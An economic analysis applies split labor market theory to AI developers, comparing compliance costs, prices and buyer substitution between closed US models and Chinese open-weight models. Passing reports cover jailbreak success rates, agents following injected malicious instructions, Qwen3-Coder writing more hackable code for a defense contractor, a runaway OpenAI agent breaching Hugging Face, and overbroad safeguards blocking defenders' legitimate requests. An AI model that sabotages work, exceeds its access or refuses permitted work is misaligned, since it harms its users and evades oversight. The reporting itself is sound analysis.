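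Choy illustrates complementary work with riveting teams in Alabama's steel industry in the 1950s. A team had a heater, a catcher, a riveter and a bucker, and the four jobs took similar skill. Employers could have formed all-white and all-Black teams, which would have competed with each other. Instead, the bucker was always Black and the other three were always white, so no white riveter could work without a Black colleague.

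The table shows how much this matters, using Choy's formula to calculate the dominant group's wage when the free-market wage is set at 100. The calculation assumes that the two groups are the same size and that doubling labor, with nothing else changed, raises output by about 59 percent.

| Arrangement | Open and reserved tasks complement each other (σ = 1) | Open and reserved tasks are close substitutes (σ = 5) |
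|---|---|---|
| Free market | 100 | 100 |
| Reserve 80 percent of tasks | 141 | 110 |
| Exclude the other group | 126 | 126 |

The dominant group gains more from keeping the other group in lesser jobs than from excluding it when their tasks are complementary, but the reverse is true when the groups are close substitutes. Choy also shows that exclusion is never the best policy if land and machinery don't matter to production, because then there is nothing to compete for. He expects exclusion more often in land-based economies than in capital-based ones, since labor is a poorer substitute for land than for capital.

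South Africa's ruling National Party debated a similar question after 1948. One faction wanted "total apartheid", which would have removed Black workers from the white economy altogether. The larger faction favored *baasskap*, or dominance, and wanted more Black workers in the white economy, but in subordinate jobs. It got most of what it wanted. This fits another of Choy's results, that once reserving jobs is the best policy, dominant workers earn more as the other group grows.

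The model may also explain why the rules later loosened. When labor is scarce, competition does dominant workers little harm, so job reservation is worth less to them. The government removed most job reservations outside mining by 1984 and most of those in mining by 1988. Black South Africans could not vote in national elections until 1994, so white voters still had the power to keep the colour bar. An explanation based on power alone would not have predicted that they would allow its removal.

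Choy's model is also relevant to Reich's argument. Historians of South Africa have long disagreed over whether apartheid hurt business by making white labor expensive or helped it by making Black labor cheap. In the model, apartheid does both, and the two effects partly cancel out. If employers had less at stake than either side supposed, that would help explain why they did little to oppose apartheid before the late 1970s.

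### Did exclusion pay white workers?

Long and three co-authors provide the best available measurement of whether a higher-priced group got what it wanted, using the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882. They studied counties in eight western states between 1850 and 1940, split by whether the Chinese share of the population in 1880 was above or below the median of 4 percent, and compared how the two sets diverged after 1882. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, statewide changes, and the early presence of railroads and mines.

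| Outcome | Estimated effect in counties with more Chinese residents |
|---|---|
| Chinese men working | −64% |
| White men working | −28% |
| Occupational income score of white workers | −4% |
| Manufacturing output | −62% |
| Number of manufacturing establishments | −54% to −69% |

These figures represent slower growth. As more people settled in the West, the average white population of a county in the sample rose from about 4,100 in 1880 to 39,100 in 1940, but it rose less in counties where more Chinese people had lived.

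Counties that attracted Chinese workers might have fallen behind for some other reason, such as exhausted mines. To check this, Long and colleagues found counties with similar characteristics in the rest of the country, where hardly any Chinese people lived. These counties mostly grew faster than their neighbors after 1880. Western counties bordering the affected ones did not gain, so the jobs did not simply move next door. The estimates include the effects of later anti-Chinese laws and informal discrimination, so they measure the effect of the whole campaign, not just the 1882 law.

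A county can have fewer white workers without its white workers having become poorer. The effects on white men born in the West were mostly close to zero. The shortfall in white workers came from men born elsewhere, many of whom would otherwise have moved there. Birthplace is only a rough guide to who had wanted the law, however, because European immigrants had shared the hostility to the Chinese.

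The income score is also crude, because it assigns each man the 1950 median income for his occupation. It can show that white workers held slightly worse jobs, but it can't detect a pay rise within a job. A 2023 working paper by Hoi followed individual American-born men from one census to another and found that wages rose for low-skilled workers after the Chinese left. Long and colleagues accept that some groups gained but still conclude that most workers lost.

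Among white men in Long and colleagues' data, only western-born miners clearly benefited, and their numbers rose where the Chinese had left. A plausible reason, based on Choy's model, is that miners compete for a fixed supply of ore, so one man's departure leaves more for the others. In much of the rest of the economy, the Chinese seem to have made white workers more productive. Counties with more skilled Chinese workers in 1880 later also had a larger shortfall of skilled white workers, although Long and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

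Reich was therefore half right here. Most white workers do not seem to have gained from exclusion, but manufacturers did not gain either, and business owners had opposed the law. The drop in manufacturing also counts against Hilton's view that exclusion did employers little harm, though lower output does not necessarily mean lower profit. Exclusion prevented undercutting in the American West, which is why Bonacich counted it as a victory for higher-priced labor, but this helped most white workers less than they had expected.

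### Prediction or hindsight?

The best-supported part of the theory is its account of how the conflict starts. When two groups can do the same work and one costs much less, the higher-priced group tends to organize against the other, and employers who rely on the cheaper group tend to object. Researchers who disagree about much else have found evidence of this in several countries. They still dispute how far employers and governments create the price gap, and whether exclusion benefits the workers who demand it.

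Predicting the outcome is harder than explaining it afterward. Australia deported its Pacific Islanders and South Africa kept its Black miners, and in hindsight the difference can be explained by whether the cheaper group could be removed. The same rule would have given an unclear forecast for California in 1880. Chinese men were already about 12 percent of the West's male workforce, and the 1882 law kept out new arrivals without deporting those already there. Western states had also barred Chinese people from buying or leasing land, and local rules restricted their access to mines and fishing grounds. Many left, some after mob violence. Newcomers were excluded, while those who stayed faced something close to caste. Bonacich's categories can describe this combination but would not have singled it out in advance.

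Choy's model is more promising as a forecasting tool, because a researcher can measure labor scarcity and estimate how far two groups' work overlaps before the political outcome is known. So far he has mostly applied it to past events, and he acknowledges that sharp tests are harder to find outside South Africa. His one real forecast is that rich countries with aging populations will increasingly admit migrants while reserving some jobs for natives. In 2019 Japan began admitting foreign workers for listed occupations such as nursing care and construction, and in 2024 it expanded the program to more than 800,000 people over five years. Choy knew about that program when he wrote, so it cannot count as a successful prediction.

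This record supports some confidence in the theory's prediction that a higher-priced group will try to restrict a cheaper competitor. The theory predicts that exclusion is more likely if the competitor's work replaces the group's own and the government can keep the competitor out, and that caste is more likely if the work is complementary or the competitor's presence is permanent. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to establish which of these conditions hold, and identify the group's political allies, before looking at what the government did.

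## How large is the compliance cost gap, and does it explain the price gap?

In Bonacich's theory, higher-priced workers react to a price difference whatever causes it. The cause matters more for AI developers, because holding every provider to the same safety requirements would remove only the part of the difference that comes from compliance costs. That part appears to be small for the largest developers, but the evidence is patchy because companies publish their prices and rarely their safety costs.

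### Three kinds of cost

Some safety costs are fixed, such as testing a model before release, which costs about the same whether the model then has one customer or a million. Others are running costs, which the developer pays on every request, such as a filter that screens each answer. The third kind is delay, meaning the income a developer loses while a finished model waits for clearance. Together they give the compliance cost of one unit, say a million tokens of output:

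cost per unit = (fixed cost + cost of delay) / units sold + running cost per unit

The compliance cost gap is the difference between two providers' compliance costs. The cheaper provider's compliance costs are rarely zero. Moonshot, for example, has to meet China's testing and registration rules before it can offer Kimi to the public there.

Compliance costs should include only spending that a requirement causes. A developer that would have tested its model anyway, because it feared lawsuits or had its own policy of testing, pays nothing extra when a law requires the test.

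That point was central to an early dispute over the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a small company with one high-risk AI system could pay up to €400,000 to comply, mostly for setting up a quality management system. The Centre for European Policy Studies, whose researchers had produced the underlying cost figures for the European Commission, replied that this was a worst case and that a company would pay far less if it already had such a system or already did much of what the Act required.

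### Fixed costs

The Commission's own estimate was much lower. It expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's value in total. But the estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models, and it covers products such as software for screening job applicants. It is a poor guide to the cost of testing whether Claude can help with biological weapons. The analyses that California's legislature prepares for bills like SB 53 don't provide that cost either, because they mainly estimate costs to the state.

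Audits of frontier models have no publicly known standard price, partly because developers often don't pay for outside testing. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded. Donors and taxpayers therefore pay some of the cost, which developers might have to pay themselves if audits became compulsory.

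Testing hours give a rough idea of one compliance cost. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If they spent 5,000 hours at $500 an hour (both numbers are invented), the testing cost $2.5 million, which Anthropic earns in about twenty minutes. Computing time, salaries for the people who build the safeguards, and paperwork would add to this. For example, Anthropic's safety policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, with room for outside review, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

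The cost of security is harder to estimate. A closed developer has to protect its weights from theft, while an open-weight developer no longer needs to once it has published them. This difference in cost could be large, but much of it would exist without any safety rule, because the weights are also the closed developer's most valuable property.

The most promising source for a total was Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published it on October 26, 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Its main spending breakdowns list computing, stock-based pay and charitable donations separately, but not safety. A prospectus may also be a poor source for such a number. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to pay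 real costs for safety to sound like a normal business.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported the following year that the research team never got it. Even if it had, the spending would have been voluntary and so not a compliance cost.

### Running costs

Filters are the best-documented running cost. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper Anthropic researchers published in early 2025, describes separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. In tests, attempts to extract forbidden information succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent of the time with them. The filters also raised the computing cost of answering by 23.7 percent and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests.

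A year later, a second version eliminated most of the extra computing. It runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computing. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 percent, and the filter refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. A cost estimate based on the first version would have been more than twenty times too high within a year, which is a reason to distrust any fixed figure for the safety burden, including the 1 percent. Attackers also improve, which could push the cost back up.

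The computing figures understate the cost of refusals, because a customer whose legitimate request fails may leave. Fable 5 went on sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A weaker model usually costs the developer less to run, but it gives the customer a worse answer. Anthropic acknowledged in its June statement that many users found the safeguards too broad, but it hasn't put a number on the lost sales.

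Anthropic may have had such losses in the third quarter, when its revenue grew by about 47 percent, after 144 percent in the quarter before. Mowshowitz linked the slowdown partly to problems with how Fable retains customers' data. If Anthropic keeps the data to watch for misuse, any business it lost over this would be an ongoing cost of safety. But Mowshowitz also pointed to unpopular Claude models and a strong new model from OpenAI, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each factor contributed.

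### The cost of delay

Delay may be the most expensive of the three, because AI models become outdated quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026).

The third-quarter results allow a rough calculation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives revenue of $16,956 million for the three months to September 30, or about $184 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise that by 10 percent (an invented figure) and has to wait 30 days, the longest period of government access in the US voluntary framework:

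0.10 × $184 million × 30 ≈ $550 million

Delaying a model's release by one month could cost a developer as much as a very large annual budget for testing and audits. The developer would save little during the delay. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that about 70 percent of the value of Anthropic's main computing contracts was non-cancellable, so the company must pay for the machines even if it has no new model to sell. It could recover some of the loss by using them for training.

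The real figure could also be close to zero. Government testers can test the model while the developer finishes its own checks. The 30 days would then add nothing to the schedule. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6, the one comparable case, lasted less than two weeks, and selected partners could use the model during that time.

A delay costs a developer less if all its competitors have to wait too, because customers have nowhere better to go and the income is mostly postponed. But open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the US framework. In December 2026 Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models, so a 30-day wait that Moonshot doesn't share would use up about a third of the closed developers' lead.

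### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic has once taken its best products offline because of a government order. It launched Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and the Commerce Department's letter barring foreign users arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and in response the company turned off Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

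The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The company watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, and the government has not published its own account. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the models came back on July 1, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, still without explaining them.

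Anthropic has not said publicly what those nineteen days cost. Its revenue in the second quarter averaged about $127 million a day, so losing all of it for nineteen days would have cost about $2.4 billion. The actual loss must have been far smaller, because most of its models kept running and Fable had been on sale for only three days. Revenue for the quarter more than doubled, and the company made an operating profit of $974 million. The shutdown may have slowed growth, but we can't tell from the quarterly totals.

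There is also no public record of where the customers went. Switching to an older Claude model was easiest, because it needed no new contract and little new code. Some customers may have tried OpenAI or an open-weight model. If any left for good, the loss would not show up until later quarters.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that similar orders could follow and do "significant reputational harm". A Reuters story in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), also quotes a warning about "material revenue losses", but that warning concerns a different dispute. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

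That dispute is one reason to be careful about calling the June order a safety cost. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal district court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company, although an appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label in September. These events don't prove that the June order had the same motive, but they make it hard to treat the order as an ordinary cost of being a safety-conscious developer.

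The order also lacked most features of a safety requirement. It set no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance, and the company had already let the government test the model. It applied to only one company and restricted users by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A developer can budget for an audit, but it can only insure itself against an order like this one or try to stay on good terms with the people who issue such orders.

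Even so, the episode exposed a difference between closed and open developers, because Anthropic could obey but Moonshot could not have recalled Kimi from everyone who had downloaded it. Closed developers can be made to withdraw a model suddenly because they control access to it, and they would have that disadvantage even if they met no safety requirements.

### Why the same rules weigh more on small firms

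A fixed cost adds very little to the cost of each unit a large company sells. If Anthropic's fixed and delay costs came to $500 million a year, they would be about 0.7 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. For a company with $50 million in annual revenue, costs of only $5 million would be 10 percent of revenue.

The table applies the formula to both companies. All the inputs are invented except the large company's revenue. Each company charges $10 per million tokens and spends 20 cents of that on filters and monitoring. An unvetted provider with no safety costs sells the same amount for $2.

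| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $67.8 billion | $50 million |
| Fixed cost plus delay | $500 million | $5 million |
| Units sold (millions of tokens) | 6.78 billion | 5 million |
| Fixed cost plus delay, per unit | $0.07 | $1.00 |
| Running cost per unit | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Compliance cost per unit | $0.27 | $1.20 |
| Share of the $8 price gap | 3% | 15% |

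The small developer's fixed and delay costs are a hundredth of the large one's, but its compliance cost per unit is more than four times as high. This comparison depends heavily on the small developer's $5 million fixed cost. If regulators let small developers file a short form and that cost fell to $500,000, it would drop to ten cents per unit, and the two developers would have nearly the same compliance cost per unit. If both needed the same full set of tests for $50 million, the small developer would spend its entire revenue on them.

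Delay fits this pattern less well, because a company with more sales loses more for each day it waits. But a small company can still suffer more if it has one product and little cash.

California's revenue threshold would spare the small developer in the table most of that state's duties, but the EU has no revenue threshold. Firms that have just crossed a threshold may be in the hardest position, because they take on the full set of duties with a fraction of the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic. Members of a higher-priced group of AI developers could therefore disagree about how heavy the rules should be, even while they all object to cheaper competitors.

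### What the two kinds of provider charge

Developers usually quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the text the model writes (output) than for the text a customer sends (input). PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) charted output prices for leading American models as of July 17, including prices of $30 and $50. It divided the models into a "commodity floor" and a "reliability premium", with Google's Gemini between them. Newer models have since replaced several of those it charted.

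Kimi K3 approached the performance of the American frontier "at a fraction of the cost", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. That gives the direction of the price gap but not its size. List prices from the summer of 2025 suggest how large it can be, although all four of these models are now old:

| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
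|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | $15.00 | $75.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | $1.25 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | $0.60 | $2.50 |

Kimi's output cost a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet's and a thirtieth as much as Claude Opus's. But Opus also cost seven and a half times as much as GPT-5, although Anthropic and OpenAI worked under much the same safety rules, and five times as much as Sonnet, which Anthropic also makes. Requirements that apply equally to two products can't explain much of the difference between their prices. PitchBook's 2026 chart supports this, because the models at both the cheap and expensive ends come from large American companies.

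List price is only part of what a buyer pays, just as wages were only part of Bonacich's price of labor. PitchBook suggests comparing the cost of a completed task, which is the cost of one attempt times the expected number of attempts. Suppose the insurance startup sends a model 20,000 tokens of claim documents and gets a 2,000-token reply. At the 2025 prices, one attempt costs 9 cents with Sonnet and 1.7 cents with Kimi. If Kimi needed two attempts and Sonnet one, Kimi would still be cheaper, at 3.4 cents. But if an employee also spent ten cents' worth of time catching Kimi's failed attempt, the total for Kimi would be 13.4 cents. The number of attempts is made up, but the example shows how a large gap in list prices can shrink or reverse without any change in safety costs.

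Neither price includes the cost of a disaster. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If safety requirements prevent some incidents, an unvetted provider's low price leaves other people to pay part of its costs. The same is true of a compliant developer to the extent that its safeguards fail.

### Could compliance explain the gap?

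The S-1 doesn't disclose what Anthropic spends on safety, but its figures can be used to calculate an upper limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the company took in $11.6 billion, spent $5.6 billion on computing, and had about $5 billion in other operating costs. Counting all of that $5 billion as safety compliance greatly overstates the cost, since it includes most of the payroll. Even with that assumption, and with the old filters' 23.7 percent overhead applied to all computing, including training, the total is about $6.1 billion, or a little over half of revenue.

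A competitor with no compliance costs but otherwise the same business could therefore have charged slightly less than half of Anthropic's prices. In 2025 Kimi charged a sixth of Sonnet's price. Even under these extreme assumptions, most of what made Kimi cheap must have been something other than lower compliance costs. The calculation leaves out the cost of delay, because lost income never appears as an expense, and it uses a company-wide average that may not fit every model. With more sensible assumptions, compliance would account for a few percent of a large developer's price.

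Research on environmental rules suggests something similar. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which argues against the idea that countries must give up AI safety rules to stay ahead, cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. A small cost difference might move more customers in AI, though, because anyone with an internet connection can switch providers, while a steel buyer has to pay for shipping from a country with laxer rules.

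### Where the rest of the gap comes from

Profit after all expenses is a weak explanation for the price gap. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was about 8 percent of revenue, so giving all of it up would have cut prices by only about 8 percent. Customers also pay for the training of new models, so the margin over the cost of answering requests is probably much wider. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO* that the company earned $2.08 for each dollar of computing that quarter, even with training costs included.

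Competition is already reducing that margin. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, and suggested that competitors' price cuts might be responsible. Bonacich observed that workers bargain less boldly when their employer has a cheaper alternative. AI developers may be in the same position, though their customers' cheaper alternative could just as well be OpenAI as Moonshot.

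A model's size directly affects how much it costs to run. Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion for each token, which kept the computing per token low. Closed developers don't publish the sizes of their main models, so outsiders can't say how much of the price gap model size explains.

Hardware costs depend on when and how a company buys. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. If the premium was only 10 percent, Anthropic paid about $450 million extra in three months. That is nearly as much as the $500 million assumed above for a full year of fixed compliance costs and delay.

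Efficient use of hardware can matter even more. In March 2025 DeepSeek published its costs for one day of serving its models. Renting the machines would have cost $87,072, and the day's traffic would have brought in $562,027 if every user had paid R1's list price. Actual income was much lower because many people used the service free, and the figures leave out training and salaries. R1's output price was $2.19 per million tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's comparable o1. DeepSeek could apparently charge less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price and still cover the cost of its machines several times over.

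Both sides receive subsidies. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some large data centers that used domestic chips. American developers are subsidized by their investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so it spent about $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Without investors' money, OpenAI would have had to charge more or spend less, so this subsidy may have narrowed the price gap.

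Distillation lowers the cost of making a model, because the developer can train it on the answers of a competitor's model instead of doing all the research itself. American officials have accused Chinese labs of doing this, and Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering sanctions over it. The savings are hard to estimate. Distillation doesn't reduce the cost of running the model, so it can't explain a low price at a host that pays only for machines.

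Freely downloadable weights explain that price better. When a dozen hosts can download the same model, none of them has to recover what it cost to develop, and a host that charges much more than its running cost will lose customers to the others. The price therefore covers none of the developer's fixed costs, including any spending on safety. If a government made Moonshot put Kimi through the same tests as Claude, Moonshot's costs would rise, but a host in Virginia would have no reason to charge more. Moonshot might respond by keeping its next model closed, and then the price could rise.

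This result fits poorly with equalization. In Bonacich's account, a minimum wage narrowed the price difference because employers had to pay it for each worker they hired. With testing rules, the developer pays once and the hosts' prices don't change. Only requirements that add a cost to every request, such as compulsory filters at each host, would raise the price the startup pays for Kimi, and at 1 percent of computing cost, filters would barely raise it.

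## Would buyers treat the two kinds of provider as interchangeable?

A cheaper seller threatens a more expensive one only if buyers will accept its work instead. If they won't, the market is segmented and, under Bonacich's theory, the higher-priced group has little reason to fight the cheaper one. Private American companies were largely free to use Chinese open-weight models in 2026, so their choices are a fair test of whether AI buyers treat the two kinds of provider as interchangeable.

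### When is assurance worth paying for?

A buyer pays for every task and pays again for the ones that go wrong:

full cost = price + failure rate × cost of a failure

Suppose an audited provider charges $10 per task and fails 0.5 percent of the time, while an unvetted provider charges $2 and fails 2 percent of the time. Choosing the audited provider adds $8 to the price and avoids 1.5 failures per hundred tasks, so it is the better buy if

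0.015 × cost of a failure > $8

That means a failure has to cost the buyer more than about $533.

These numbers are invented, but a five-to-one price ratio is realistic. *Can a Chinese Startup Tank the OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs?* (Boolchandani, 2026), an article on an investment platform's blog, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis spent $4,811 to run the most capable Claude model through ten evaluations and $948 to run the most capable Kimi model through the same ten.

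The insurance startup might lose $20 when a model misreads a routine claim and an employee corrects it, but $5,000 or more if a wrongly worded denial letter leads to a lawsuit. Even one company might therefore want different providers for different tasks.

A buyer could also combine the two providers. If the cheap model attempted every task and passed the hardest tenth to the audited provider, the average price per task would be $3, which is $2 for the cheap model plus a tenth of the audited provider's $10. If most of the cheap model's failures would have come from that hardest tenth, the overall failure rate might drop to 0.8 percent.

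| Cost of one failure | Audited provider only | Unvetted provider only | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10.10 | $2.40 | $3.16 |
| $500 | $12.50 | $12.00 | $7.00 |
| $5,000 | $35.00 | $102.00 | $43.00 |

With these numbers, the combination is cheapest when a failure costs between about $83 and $2,333. The combination works only if the cheap model reliably flags the tasks it can't do. If it gives a confident wrong answer, the audited provider never receives the task.

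Three kinds of market are possible under this arithmetic. If failures cost most buyers little, the two providers compete in a single market and the unvetted one undercuts the audited one, as in Bonacich's theory. If some buyers have very low stakes and the rest very high ones, they split into two separate markets, and the providers hardly compete. If combining the two providers works well, most buyers use both, but the audited provider gets only a tenth of the tasks. It could still end up with more work than before if cheaper AI led buyers to run more than ten times as many tasks.

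All this assumes that audited models have fewer of the failures the buyer cares about. A model can pass a test for dangerous abilities without being any better at reading insurance claims, and if both providers fail equally often, buyers have no reason to pay the extra $8.

### What buyers have done

The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Boolchandani reports that Chinese models had about 1 percent of its usage in 2024 and more than 60 percent by May 2026. The share among American companies was lower, but it stayed above 30 percent every week from February 8, 2026 and peaked at 46 percent, according to *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

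These are shares of tokens, not spending. If Chinese models handled 46 percent of the tokens at a fifth of other models' price, they would receive about 15 percent of the spending. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models, and a bank that contracts directly with Anthropic won't appear in its data.

But companies that run an open-weight model themselves don't appear there either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating jointly with the House Select Committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Both committee chairmen want American alternatives, so they have reason to stress the problem, but the most useful details came from the companies themselves.

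Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending is a poor measure of how much companies use Chinese models.

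At some companies, cheaper providers have replaced more expensive ones, which is the kind of undercutting Bonacich described. Boolchandani reports that the startup Lindy moved from Claude to DeepSeek, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half by switching to Kimi and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Coinbase did this while using more tokens than before.

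Startups may depend on the cheaper models most. In the best-known estimate, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that 80 percent of the startups that pitch to the firm and use open-source models build on Chinese ones. His estimate excludes startups that use only closed models. If a quarter of all startups used open models, it would imply that 20 percent of all startups build on Chinese models. Huxiu also reports that nearly half of surveyed startups run their products directly on open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, but the figure comes from a trade group campaigning against a ban.

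The evidence for separate markets is weaker. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, says that banks, defense agencies and other regulated buyers won't buy a Chinese model at any price. He has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells to those buyers, but Cohere's revenue did grow sixfold in a year. He also describes buyers rejecting models because of their origin, and a bank that rejects Kimi for being Chinese might still accept an American open-weight model that nobody has audited.

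Some customers use both kinds of provider together, according to Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, whose software connects thousands of companies to AI models. In Boolchandani's account, Ghodsi described customers adopting an "advisor model", in which a cheap open-source model does most of the work and calls on a frontier model from OpenAI or Anthropic only when it gets stuck. "You can curb costs really well this way," he said. Boolchandani puts the split at 90 percent easy work and 10 percent hard, but that seems to be an illustration, not a measurement.

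The cheaper model in such a combination can come from a vetted provider. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told customers in May that Google's largest cloud clients could save over a billion dollars a year by moving 80 percent of their work to Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its cheaper models. A compliant developer can therefore compete for both the easy and the hard work, whereas the higher-paid workers in Bonacich's theory would have to accept a pay cut to do so.

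Safeguards can also make the compliant product the worse one. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, discovered that a runaway OpenAI agent had broken into its systems. According to Huxiu, Hugging Face's staff first asked closed American models to help analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's and blocked them. The staff used GLM-5.2 instead, for reasons unrelated to price.

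### What tests of the cheaper models found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found them behind American models in performance, security and even cost. A model with a low price per token can still cost more for a given result. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

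The two security results matter to different people. If someone hides instructions in an insurance claim and the startup's agent follows them, the startup may lose its customers' data. If a criminal uses a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek to write malware, the startup loses nothing unless it is the victim. The startup would therefore pay for protection against hidden instructions, but probably not for protection against jailbreaks.

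The performance gap has narrowed since. CAISI still placed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking behind leading American models in November 2025. In an April 2026 test, it found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Any buyer satisfied with the best models of eight months earlier would find a model with an eight-month lag good enough.

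In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi's safeguards didn't block any of these attempts. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results compare the models' hacking ability but not how safe they are to sell.

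The gap in hacking skill may not have lasted long. The House committees reported that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. That developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, also called the model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work.

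A buyer cannot get the failure rates it needs from any of these tests. An insurer that uses a model to draft replies to policyholders does not need the model to be good at hacking, and the share of claims the model misreads depends on the claims, the instructions and any retraining the insurer has done.

### Hidden quality

Buyers can measure some differences themselves. If one provider fails on 0.5 percent of tasks and another on 2 percent, the startup would have to check about 860 tasks from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is manageable if mistakes are obvious, such as a wrong date.

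Security flaws are harder to see. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a test in which code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the client was a US defense contractor. If a tenth of its programs had such a flaw in the normal case, the rate for the contractor would be 11.9 percent, and a buyer would need experts to review about 4,200 programs from each case to detect the difference reliably. Few buyers would think to look for it. Closed models can also have hidden defects, which sometimes even the developers who test them miss.

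The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. If used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. The same could happen to safety spending. Suppose a failure costs the startup $1,000. The audited provider's lower failure rate is then worth $15 per task, well above the extra $8. But if the startup thinks the lower rate has only an even chance of being real, it values the difference at $7.50 and buys the cheaper model.

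### What certification and insurance can do

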